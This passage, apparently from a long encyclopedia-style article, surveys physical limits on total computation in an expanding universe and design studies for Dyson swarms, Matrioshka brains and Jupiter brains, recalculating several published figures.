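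Dark energy could also weaken so much that gravity reverses the expansion, ending in a Big Crunch. Schilling describes this as a remote possibility. A traveller's reach in a collapsing universe would still be limited, because time runs out. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* states that such a universe has an event horizon exactly when the integral of dt/a(t) up to the final moment is finite.

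If dark energy fades away without the universe collapsing, the horizon disappears. In the best fit of Camilleri and colleagues, extended into the future, acceleration ends in about 10 billion years, when the universe is 1.8 times its present size. Light that leaves today passes the 16.5 billion light year mark after roughly 33 billion years and keeps going. A probe that launches once at half light speed and coasts still has a finite reach, because expansion keeps reducing its momentum, but its limit rises from 4.3 to about 19 billion light years. A probe that stops to relaunch has no limit, and no delay, however long, puts a galaxy permanently out of reach.

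That extension is speculative. Cosmologists chose the formula for w because it summarises past expansion in two numbers, and no theory requires dark energy to follow it for another 10 billion years.

Even with unlimited range, the machines might collect only a finite amount of material. Ord notes that many physicists expect most matter to decay one day, so machines arriving late enough would find only scattered particles that could take more energy to collect than they yield. In a large enough universe, the machines would also eventually meet machines from other civilizations expanding towards them, and each civilization would end up with a finite share.

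## Calculations of the total computation the universe allows

A machine can erase more bits with the same energy if it releases its heat somewhere colder. Converting the whole Sun into energy would yield 1.8 × 10^47 joules. At the Landauer limit, this is enough for about 6 × 10^67 erasures at 300 K, or 7 × 10^69 at the sky's present temperature of 2.7 K. In the far future the sky's temperature will approach about 2.2 × 10^-30 K, and the same energy would then be enough for 8 × 10^99.

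Waiting for the sky to cool multiplies the total possible computation by about 10^30. All the matter that light leaving today could ever reach totals only about 2 × 10^22 solar masses, so the temperature at which a machine releases its heat matters more than the number of galaxies it reaches. If the universe could cool forever, a finite store of energy might even be enough for unlimited computing.

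### Dyson's hibernation argument

Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that unlimited computing was possible, before astronomers knew that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He assumed that a mind depends on the structure of its body and not on the material, so it could move into whatever material suited a colder universe. He also proposed a scaling rule. If a creature were copied with all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences, slowed by that factor.

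Under this rule, a creature at temperature T has moments of thought at a rate proportional to T. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, which costs energy proportional to T, so the creature's power is proportional to T². In symbols,

u = f ∫ T dt and P = k f Q T²,

where u is the number of moments and Q is the entropy produced in each, in units of k. Dyson set f at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a person has about one moment of thought per second. A person gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q roughly 10^23.

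If the creature lets its temperature fall with time as t^-p, where p is more than 1/2 and at most 1, the number of moments grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite.

The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. Dyson showed that the most heat a cold body can radiate is proportional to T³ and to the number of electrons in it. Halving the temperature cuts the heat a creature produces to a quarter but the heat it can radiate to an eighth, so below some temperature it overheats. For a society as complex as humanity with as many electrons as Earth's biosphere, this temperature is about 10^-21 K by Dyson's formula. A society that cannot cool any further uses energy at a steady minimum rate and eventually runs out.

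His solution was for the creature to hibernate, sleeping most of the time while its radiator keeps working. If the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to T, the number of moments is proportional to the integral of t^-2p and the energy to the integral of t^-3p. The number of moments is then unlimited and the energy finite if p is more than 1/3 but not more than 1/2.

If p = 0.4, the creature's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall by a factor of 100 each time the universe becomes 100,000 times older. The number of moments it has lived still grows about tenfold, while its remaining energy falls to a tenth. In a universe containing only matter, the background radiation cools as t^(-2/3), fast enough to stay below the creature's temperature.

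### The horizon temperature

In 2000 the physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that this plan fails if dark energy is constant. An event horizon gives off faint thermal radiation, as a black hole does, and its temperature is

T = ħH / 2πk,

where H is the expansion rate. Constant dark energy makes H approach a constant, so the temperature does too. Anything colder than the horizon radiation warms up to match it. Refrigerating a machine below that temperature saves no energy overall.

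Published values of the horizon temperature differ because they are based on different expansion rates. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives 2.67 × 10^-30 K, which corresponds to today's rate. The rate is still falling and will level off at about 83% of its present value, which gives the 2.2 × 10^-30 K in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. The lower figure applies to the far future. The microwave background will cool below that temperature in a little over a trillion years.

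Dyson's scheme fails if there is a minimum temperature, however long the creature sleeps. Each moment uses at least kQT of energy, so energy E supports at most E/kQT moments, with T now fixed at the horizon temperature. The rest energy of one kilogram would support about 3 × 10^46 moments of human complexity. At one moment per second, that is a finite total of about 10^39 years of experience. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the horizon radiation can't serve as a power source either, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the body then gains.

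They also argued that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, and nobody will be awake to repair it. A machine also receives only a finite number of background photons over all time, so it eventually loses thermal contact with the sky. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this last problem disappears if there is a horizon, because its radiation never fades. Constant dark energy produces such a horizon, but it also makes hibernation useless.

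### How much energy could reach one place

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilization could ever gather at its home. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines moving outwards at nearly the speed of light. Wherever the shell meets matter, it leaves instructions for building a plant that converts the matter into radiation and beams it home. The plant could do this by squeezing the matter into tiny black holes, which evaporate almost at once. Sending radiation is better than sending matter because the expansion of the universe drains the kinetic energy of slow-moving matter faster than it drains the energy of light.

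To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that the universe already expands exponentially, which puts the event horizon at a distance of c/H, or 14 billion light years for a Hubble constant of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Let x be a piece of matter's present distance as a fraction of c/H.

The machines reach this matter when the universe has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − x), and the radiation arrives home when it has grown by 1/(1 − 2x). Light stretches in proportion to the universe, so the share of the energy that arrives is

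(1 − 2x) / (1 − x).

For matter a quarter of the way to the horizon (x = 1/4), the universe expands by a third before the machines arrive and reaches twice its starting size by the time the radiation gets home, so two thirds of the energy survives. At x = 0.4, only a third survives. Radiation sent from x = 1/2 or beyond never gets home.

Matter between x and x + dx makes up 3x² dx of all the matter now inside the horizon. Adding up the shells gives the share of its energy that reaches home:

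The integral 3 ∫ x² (1 − 2x)/(1 − x) dx from x = 0 to x = 1/2 equals 17/8 − 3 ln 2, or about 4.6%.

Krauss and Starkman published a smaller figure, 1/64, or about 1.6%. Their integral mistakenly includes a factor of (1 − x)³ for the thinning of matter while the machines travel. Each shell's volume grows by the same factor as its density falls, so its mass stays the same.

The published totals are 3.5 × 10^67 joules and, at the horizon temperature, 1.35 × 10^120 erased bits. Removing the factor multiplies both by 2.9, giving about 1.0 × 10^68 joules and 3.9 × 10^120 bits. The total is still finite. Krauss and Starkman noted that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, it would reach their limit within about 600 years. Multiplying the limit by 2.9 adds a little over two years.

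Assuming exponential expansion also lowers the total. Repeating the corrected calculation with Ord's constants gives almost the same share, 4.5%, but puts the horizon farther away, at 16.5 billion light years, so it encloses more matter. The energy harvested rises to about 1.7 × 10^68 joules, enough for 8 × 10^120 erasures at the final horizon temperature.

These figures include dark matter, which makes up about 85% of all matter and nobody knows how to convert into radiation. Leaving it out reduces the last figure to about 1.2 × 10^120, which happens to be close to the published total.

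Sandberg and colleagues considered shipping the matter home instead, with rockets that burn part of it as fuel. In their rough calculation, 7.7% of the mass inside the horizon gets home, about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster of galaxies. This too assumes that the rockets can burn dark matter. If they cannot use dark matter or diffuse gas, the yield falls by a factor of about 100.

### Computing on the spot

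The machines could avoid the losses in transit by computing where they find the matter and sending home only the results. Their time is limited, because they must transmit before the horizon cuts them off. In the exponential model, a machine at distance x has

t = (1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x].

A machine a quarter of the way to the horizon has about 15 billion years to compute, while one close to the halfway point has almost none. Krauss and Starkman multiplied each machine's time by the maximum rate that Lloyd derived from the Margolus-Levitin theorem, 2E/πħ. They concluded that computing on the spot allows about a sixth of the total computation available at home.

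That ratio leaves out a factor of ln 2. Including it makes the on-the-spot total about 1/8.6 of the published central total. Also removing the extra (1 − x)³ from both calculations makes the on-the-spot total about 1/9.5 of the published one, or about 4 × 10^119 operations.

The ratio matters less than it seems to, because the central total counts erasures, which use up energy, while the on-the-spot total counts reversible steps, which do not. The on-the-spot total is also open to Jordan's objection.

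The machine at x = 1/4 has to finish by the time the universe has quadrupled in size, when the sky is still at 0.7 K. Erasing a bit on the spot would release about 3 × 10^29 times as much heat as erasing one at the horizon temperature. A civilization that wants its distant machines to send results home therefore has to either bring the energy back or rely almost entirely on reversible computing.

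### Totals for everything within reach

The central total applies to a civilization that wants all its results in one place. If separate groups of galaxies can each use their own matter and never exchange results, nothing is lost in transit and no deadline applies. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much mass a coasting probe launched at 99% of light speed could reach. The last column shows how many erasures that mass would allow if all of it were converted to energy and used at the final horizon temperature.

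| Material | Mass (kilograms) | Share of the total | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 2.7 × 10^47 | 0.001% | 1 × 10^117 |
| Stars, including dead ones | 1.9 × 10^50 | 0.8% | 8 × 10^119 |
| Black holes | 5.7 × 10^48 | 0.02% | 2 × 10^118 |
| Gas between stars | 6.0 × 10^49 | 0.3% | 3 × 10^119 |
| Gas between galaxies | 3.2 × 10^51 | 14% | 1 × 10^121 |
| Dark matter | 1.9 × 10^52 | 85% | 8 × 10^121 |
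| All | 2.3 × 10^52 | 100% | 1 × 10^122 |

Planets and stars, which people usually imagine converting into computers, contain less than 1% of the energy. Most ordinary matter is thin gas between galaxies, and the table doesn't include the energy needed to collect it.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* derives a limit on total computation that does not depend on the fuel. A horizon's entropy is proportional to its area, and the final event horizon's is about 3 × 10^122 k. The second law, extended to include horizons, implies that a civilization confined to one such region can never dispose of more entropy than this. Dividing by k ln 2 gives a limit of about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, whether the entropy leaves as heat or goes into a stock of orderly matter.

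| Calculation | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Krauss and Starkman, as published | Erasures at one centre | 1.35 × 10^120 |
| The same without the extra factor | Erasures at one centre | 3.9 × 10^120 |
| The same with Ord's constants | Erasures at one centre | 8 × 10^120 |
| All matter reachable at 99% of light speed | Erasures in regions that lose contact | 1 × 10^122 |
| Horizon entropy | Most erasures possible in one region | 5 × 10^122 |

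The totals differ because they measure different things. Bringing energy to one centre loses more than 95% of it, which accounts for most of the gap between the third and fourth rows. The entropy ceiling is higher still because there is not enough fuel to reach it. Disposing of that much entropy as heat at the horizon temperature would take about 10^70 joules, but *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* puts the energy of all matter inside the event horizon at 4.6 × 10^69.

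All the totals assume that machines can release heat at almost exactly the horizon temperature, which would be extremely slow. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a radiator 50 million parsecs in radius, the size of a supercluster, would need about 10^17 years at 10^-30 K to shed the entropy of one bit. It would actually take even longer, because thermal radiation at that temperature has a wavelength about a thousand times the radiator's width, and Krauss and Starkman note that a body radiates poorly at wavelengths much larger than itself.

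Sandberg and colleagues also worked out what a civilization of that size could do with about 2 × 10^45 kilograms of ordinary matter:

| Working temperature | Time to use up the energy | Erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2 × 10^90 |
| 10^-8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| 10^-30 K | about 10^132 years | 10^115 |

They print 10^80 for the first row, but their own power and temperature give about 2 × 10^90.

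Experiments show only that protons last at least about 10^34 years on average. If they decay soon after that, a civilization working at 10^-30 K would manage fewer than 10^17 erasures before its matter fell apart. The warmest option would then be by far the best of the three. Sandberg and colleagues regard 10^-8 K as the more realistic choice if matter lasts. Above that temperature, heat causes most of the errors in stored bits, and below it quantum tunnelling does, so further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable. At 10^-8 K, each joule allows 270 million times as many erasures as at the temperature of today's sky, a gain far smaller than 10^30.

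### Whether it pays to wait

Erasing a bit will take less energy as the universe cools, and Sandberg and colleagues used this to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. Their aestivation hypothesis, named for the way some animals sleep through hot seasons, is that old civilizations have already claimed their territory and are now dormant until the universe gets colder. Waiting could let them do 10^30 times as much computing per joule. By their estimate, the Earth's mass-energy alone would then power more erasures than burning the entire observable universe would today.

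The argument applies to reversible computers too, since they must still erase some information. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that civilizations can coordinate well enough to stay dormant, can defend their territory, and do not heavily discount the distant future.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the thermodynamic argument for the hypothesis. They argue that one bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of memory at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

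An engine running between two sealed bodies at different temperatures can power a machine that erases memory and pushes the entropy into the colder body, until the two temperatures are equal. No heat escapes into the sky, so the sky's temperature doesn't affect the number of bits erased. Today's universe is full of bodies out of equilibrium with each other, and all of them could absorb entropy in this way.

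Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed that a civilization's store of resources can supply work but cannot absorb entropy, so erasing a bit always means releasing heat into the sky. Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* gives a raised weight, a charged battery and a tank of gas as examples of the resources Sandberg's group had in mind. A civilization that had only this kind of store, and could release heat only into the sky, would gain by waiting.

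Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting pays once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and that matter has come to a single temperature. They model the matter as a reservoir with constant heat capacity C. As it cools by dT_R, an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of the heat into work, where T is the temperature of the sky. Adding this up while the reservoir cools to T, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of erasures:

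N = (C / k ln 2)(x − 1 − ln x),

where x is the starting temperature of the reservoir divided by the temperature of the sky. If x is 10, the bracket is 6.7 and N is 9.7 C/k. If x is 100, the bracket is 94.4 and N is 136 C/k.

Suppose the reservoir starts ten times hotter than the sky, and the sky will later become ten times colder. A civilization that waits for the sky to cool before running its engine gets 136 C/k of computation. If it runs the engine at once, it gets 9.7 C/k, and running it again after the sky has cooled adds another 9.7, for a total of about 19. If it runs the engine continuously as the sky cools, it gets almost nothing after the first 9.7, because each 1% drop in the sky's temperature yields only about 0.00007 C/k, and it takes about 230 such drops to cool the sky tenfold.

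For a very cold sky, the formula is close to the reservoir's energy divided by kT ln 2, so it gives the same gain that Sandberg and colleagues calculated. The two groups disagree about what a civilization should do before the sky gets that cold. According to Bennett and colleagues, it can compute and erase as much as it likes, as long as it keeps the entropy in matter it controls. A sealed store still has all its energy, and each early erasure reduces the number available later by exactly one. If a civilization holding the Sun's mass-energy erased one bit for every atom in the Sun, about 10^57 bits, it would lose less than one part in 10^42 of the 8 × 10^99 erasures available at the end. If it radiated the same energy into today's sky, it would get 7 × 10^69 erasures and have no energy left.

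They add that even matter already in equilibrium is worth taking over. A civilization could fill an insulated box with background radiation, keep it while the sky outside cools, and then use the temperature difference between the box and other sealed stores to power more erasures. The falling sky temperature therefore gives even a patient civilization a reason to expand quickly and seal up such stores long before the universe is cold.

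The critics are right about the thermodynamics. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Part of the hypothesis still holds, because the largest share of the total computation still comes at the end. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime, so a patient civilization loses little by letting its stars shine if machines can later convert the rest into energy. The critique removes the reason to be dormant, but it does not show that a patient civilization would be conspicuous.

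Both sides rely on simplified models of the far future. Bennett and colleagues treat the sky as an infinite heat bath, although a finite region contains only a finite number of photon states. They also note that cooling to about 10^-31 K would not work as assumed if photons had a tiny mass, and experiments rule out only masses at least about 10^17 times larger than that.

A civilization may also need answers early. In the LessWrong discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, one commenter argues that an advanced AI would want results soon because it could use them to influence the fate of the universe. Another replies that the matter of a single star system might supply enough computing to get those results. If so, a civilization could use a tiny part of its resources for planning and save the rest.

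### Reversible steps have no known total

Constant dark energy rules out an endless series of erasures, but not an endless series of reversible steps. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* applies the Margolus-Levitin theorem to the largest mass that fits inside the horizon as an ordinary black hole, and gets at most 2.3 × 10^103 operations per second, reversible or not. This bound, again subject to Jordan's objection, limits the rate of computation but not the total over unlimited time.

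Searching for a secret key shows the difference between erasing bits and computing reversibly. A conventional machine trying keys one by one erases about one bit per guess. At the final horizon temperature, all the matter inside the event horizon could supply the energy for about 2 × 10^122 guesses, enough to try every possible key of 406 bits. A quantum computer can search with reversible steps. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* proves that the energy used in such a search, multiplied by the time it takes, has a minimum that doubles with every two bits added to the key. With the same matter and 100 trillion years, roughly the time until star formation ends, a quantum computer could find with certainty a key of at most about 830 bits. More time would allow a longer key, because the search doesn't use up the energy.

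That calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong. Its author argues that physics sets no minimum error rate, so designers could in principle make errors as rare as they like. Sandberg and colleagues are less optimistic. Bits made of many atoms might hold their values for very long periods, but over about 10^65 years atoms in any solid tunnel past each other and the material flows like a liquid, and repairing it requires erasing bits.

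If errors are rare but never vanish, the total number of reversible steps is finite but could far exceed the number of erasures. Suppose one step in 10^30 goes wrong. Identifying the faulty step takes about 100 bits, which the machine must eventually erase. The entropy ceiling of 5 × 10^122 would then allow about 5 × 10^150 steps. Making errors rarer raises the total almost in proportion, and nobody has established a lower limit on the error rate.

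Even a perfect machine would run out of new things to compute. A closed reversible machine with n bits of memory has 2^n states, so it must eventually return to its starting state and repeat its computation. Krauss and Starkman argued similarly in 2000 that a finite system can carry out only finitely many distinct computations. This limit is far higher than the others, since Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster could store about 10^69 bits, and 2^(10^69) is vastly larger than 10^150.

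### If dark energy weakens

The horizon temperature stays constant only if the density of dark energy does. Freese and Kinney's *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* considers dark energy that slowly weakens, with a constant w slightly above −1. The expansion rate and the horizon temperature then both fall in proportion to 1/t. Dyson's sleeper needs to cool only as fast as t^-p, with p no more than 1/2, so it always stays warmer than the horizon. Unlimited thought on finite energy becomes possible again, even though the expansion keeps accelerating.

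The finite totals therefore depend on whether the recent hints of changing dark energy hold up. Any constant w above −1 would allow endless computing, even one too close to −1 for astronomers to tell apart from it. Freese and Kinney also studied models in which a slowly changing field drives the expansion. The universe cools fast enough for endless computing in some of these models but not in others, so a weakening of dark energy does not guarantee it.

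If dark energy strengthens instead, the horizon gets hotter with time, so it is better to compute early than to wait. Krauss and Starkman found that computing on the spot would then yield more computation than bringing the energy home, by a factor of up to 10^10 if w is −1.2.

They do not accept that a cooling horizon would save Dyson's plan. They argue that a finite machine that gives off heat must keep moving to lower energy states, and that it will run out because it has only finitely many. Freese and Kinney answer that the size of the horizon sets the lowest available energy, so a growing horizon keeps adding lower states, but they call this argument speculative and concede that a system that keeps gaining states may not count as finite. Nobody has settled the question with a full calculation.

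Krauss and Starkman also argued that a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe, because matter and radiation thin out faster than collectors can grow. Their calculation assumes that matter is evenly spread. It applies to collectors that wait for material or sweep up gas, but not to probes that fly from galaxy to galaxy, because the matter inside a galaxy does not thin out as space expands. Without a horizon, such probes could keep finding fuel for as long as galaxies last.

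In an accelerating universe, memory would be finite even if computing could go on forever, because uncollected material in time passes out of reach. Freese and Kinney conclude that life might continue indefinitely but that no individual could, because a mind with limited memory must eventually erase old memories to make room for new ones.

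## Design studies: turning a star system into a computer

Totals such as 10^122 erasures rest on the assumption that machines can collect and use matter and energy. The evidence that they could do so consists of designs on paper. In a single star system, the machines would probably start with the star's light, because the planets hold more than enough material to catch it. They would mine a planet, build collectors from the material and use the collectors' power to mine faster. Then they would build computers, and radiators to cool them.

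In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilization might eventually surround its star with material that captures most of the star's light. A solid shell would be unstable, so most designs use a Dyson swarm of collectors in separate orbits. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that the solar panels now in Earth orbit cover roughly 0.1 square kilometres. Catching all of the Sun's light at Mercury's distance would take 42 million billion square kilometres of collectors.

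### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Spreading half its mass over a sphere the size of its orbit gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect a much thinner film on stiff struts to be enough. The collectors would be lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which would beam the power back to Mercury.

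Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. About 9 gigawatts of sunlight fall on that area, and the design assumes that a third of it, 3 gigawatts, becomes usable power. A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, while the rest goes into refining or is lost. Lifting a kilogram into space takes 9 megajoules, so the first panels can lift 33 kilograms per second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If half of that is usable, it makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

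Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn raw material into collectors and place them in orbit. The table uses their inputs but treats the collectors made in each five-year cycle as a single batch that starts working when the cycle ends.

| Years since the start | Collector area (square kilometres) | Usable power (watts) | Mass lifted in the next cycle (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 × 10^9 | 5.3 × 10^9 |
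| 5 | 670 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 450,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 9.2 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 (the rest of the planet) |

After 25 years, 99.7% of Mercury would remain, and the machines would remove it in a little over two years. The batches make this estimate slightly too short. If every kilogram must wait five years before it becomes a working collector, the job takes about 36 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation falls in between, at 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

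The result depends most on whether automated machines can make everything they need from Mercury's material. If 1% of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth as specialised parts, the swarm would need about 1.7 × 10^21 kilograms of them, more than the mass of Earth's oceans. The calculation also tracks only the collectors and assumes that the mines, refineries and launchers grow just as fast.

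If the loop does close, the other numbers matter much less. In the batch version, making the machines ten times less efficient lengthens the job from 27 years to 45, and doubling the processing time lengthens it to 50.

Armstrong and Sandberg concede several problems. Collectors would shade one another and might collide, and placing new ones would get harder as the swarm filled up. By Wright's formula, randomly orbiting collectors with just enough area to cover the sphere once would catch only 63% of the light. Mercury's surface contains less iron than its core, so the first collectors might need other materials. It is unclear how the machines would cool the hot core, although they might be able to use its heat for power.

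Waste heat from the launchers looks like a worse problem than heat from the core. In the final two years of the batch version, lifting takes about 4 × 10^22 watts. If the launchers lost 1% of this as heat, and the planet's surface had to radiate it away, the surface would reach about 3,200 K, well above iron's melting point of 1,811 K. Unless the launched material carried the heat away, keeping the surface at 1,000 K would stretch the dismantling of Mercury from decades to more than 200 years, which is still very short compared with the life of a star.

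### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

Robert Bradbury proposed in 1997 that a civilization could build swarms of computers around a star, one inside another. He called the result a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost swarm runs on starlight and gives off its waste heat as infrared radiation. The next swarm absorbs that radiation, runs on it and gives off heat at a lower temperature, and so on outwards. In a 1999 post titled *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury called his paper on the idea more a collection of notes than a formal presentation.

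Bradbury estimated that such a machine could perform 10^42 operations per second on 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, the same power would allow 3.5 × 10^46 erasures per second, 35,000 times as many. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* attributes the gap to the hardware Bradbury assumed, a mechanical computer designed by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, in which molecular rods slide to block or release one another. Each operation would use 10^-16 joules.

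Bradbury's figure is also for whole processor operations, each of which handles many bits, while the Landauer figure is for single-bit erasures. If a processor operation handles 32 bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 1,100. The table shows how much computing 10^26 watts would support with various kinds of hardware.

| Hardware | Energy per step (joules) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of a result | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 3.8 × 10^38 |
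| Present logic gate, per switching event | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^41 |
| Drexler's rods, per processor operation | 10^-16 | 10^42 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K, per erasure | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 3.5 × 10^46 |
| Landauer limit at 2.7 K, per erasure | 2.6 × 10^-23 | 3.8 × 10^48 |

No machine could reach the last row, because a radiator as cold as the sky cannot lose heat to it. A sphere that radiates 10^26 watts at 300 K has a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres, slightly less than the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 3 K the radius is 2.3 × 10^15 metres, or about three light months, and the area is 300 million times larger.

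### Do nested shells help?

Wright worked out the most computing that a shell around a star could do. Radiation carries entropy as well as energy, and the cooler the surface that emits it, the more entropy it carries per joule. A shell therefore takes in starlight with little entropy and sends out the same amount of energy with much more. The difference is the entropy that its computers can produce, and each erasure produces at least k ln 2. For a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T*, a shell at temperature T can erase at most

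r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

bits per second. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, this comes to 1.7 × 10^47. The factor of 4/3 does not break the Landauer limit, because some of the heat leaves in the colder part of the radiation.

Suppose an inner shell at 1,000 K feeds an outer shell at 300 K. The Sun's surface is at about 5,772 K, so the inner shell's share of the computing is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/5,772. The outer shell's share is proportional to 1/300 − 1/1,000. Adding the two cancels the 1/1,000 terms and leaves 1/300 − 1/5,772, which is what the outer shell could do alone. The inner shell can therefore take over some of the computing but cannot increase the total.

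With imperfect engines, the inner shell reduces the total number of bits erased. Wright found that if the engines reach only the efficiency typical of a heat engine running at maximum power, the two shells would erase 19% fewer bits than the outer shell alone. He concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best design for computing at the Landauer limit.

Nesting can help computers that use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. If each operation takes the same energy at any temperature, as in Bradbury's estimate, the number of operations depends on how much work the shells can extract. That work all becomes heat, and the next shell can turn part of it into work again. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together extract 3.56 times the star's output as work, while a single shell can never extract more than the star emits. The benefit of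 extra shells disappears as the computers approach the Landauer limit.

These figures are upper limits. Wright assumes optical devices that let light through in one direction only, so that shells don't heat the star or each other. He also notes that real engineering will face constraints nobody can predict.

### How much of the system is worth converting?

A colder shell can erase more bits, but it has to be larger to radiate the same power. The next table gives the results of Wright's formula for the Sun, assuming every shell has the same mass per square metre as the Mercury collectors.

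| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | Mass | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | a third of the Moon | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | half of Earth | 1.7 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 15 | 44 Earths | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 172 | 17 Jupiters | 1.8 × 10^48 |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 1.3 Suns | 5.3 × 10^48 |

For large shells, the rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20%. Wright therefore expects civilizations to build small, hot swarms if mass is hard to obtain. If there is too little material to catch most of the light, the collectors work best as close to the star as they can survive, because each receives more power there. With enough material, the best distance for a randomly orbiting swarm is about 70% of the radius of a complete shell with the same area. At that distance, the collectors have about twice the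 area of their sphere and catch about 86% of the light.

Heat limits how close to the Sun the computers can orbit. A swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 K, and Sandberg suggests that molecular machinery might start to fail between 600 K and 1,000 K. He calculated that the best shell for erasing bits would be at 6 K and more than 4,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but he judged it far too large to build. At the density of the Mercury collectors, it would have about 11 times the Sun's mass.

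Sandberg estimates that the solar system has about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter outside the Sun that is not hydrogen or helium. Spreading all of it into a single thin shell would raise the erasure rate only about sixfold compared with a swarm made from half of Mercury, despite using a thousand times the mass. A civilization that only wanted to use starlight to erase bits would have little reason to dismantle the other planets.

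Memory and reversible computing both grow in proportion to mass, which gives more reason to use more matter. Uranos, Sandberg's design for a "Dyson brain", puts 1% of the available solid matter into collecting energy. The rest could store up to 10^52 bits. The swarm orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun and works at 395 K, where he calculates 7.9 × 10^45 erasures per second. He assumes 3 × 10^25 watts of usable power and describes this as about 30% of the Sun's output, but 30% is 1.1 × 10^26 watts, enough for 3 × 10^46 erasures per second.

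### Jupiter brains

A "Jupiter brain" packs its computers into one body the size of a planet, so signals between them travel shorter distances. Sandberg's example, Zeus, is a ball of nearly solid diamond 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of Earth. Fusion reactors outside the ball would power it. At its operating temperature of 4 K, it could radiate only 10^10 watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. Uranos can erase 30 trillion times as many, so Sandberg suggests using Zeus-like bodies as archives in orbit outside the swarm.

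The wiring would fill most of Zeus. Sandberg divides the machine into processing nodes 0.3 millimetres across, each with about 100 connections, of which only 1% reach across the whole ball. Those long connections take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes would all fit in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are easiest to cool. He counts 5 × 10^37 nodes, but that layer has room for only about 5 × 10^28. With one switch per node, each changing state every picosecond, Zeus would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations per second rather than the 10^49 he gives. Each node could hold a great many processors, though, so the true capacity could be much higher.

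In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete because nothing that compact could use the full power of a star without melting. A body the size of Jupiter would have to glow at about 18,000 K to radiate the Sun's output, three times as hot as the Sun's surface. Bradbury added that a solid planet-sized computer would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself. Zeus avoids both problems by using very little power, but this requires it to compute almost entirely with reversible steps.

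### Why none of these machines approaches Lloyd's limit

A complete 300 K swarm around the Sun could erase 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second, far fewer than the 5.4 × 10^50 reversible operations per second that Lloyd's formula allows a single kilogram. Reversible machines made of ordinary matter would also run far below that limit.

Part of the reason is that a solid computer has to hold itself together. Sandberg notes that above about 10^15 changes per second, each change involves more energy than a molecular bond can withstand, and the switch starts to break up. Bonds also limit size. If a solid diamond ball were more than about 9,760 kilometres in radius, the pressure inside would crush the crystal. Halving the density, for example by leaving gaps, doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass, but signals must travel twice as far.

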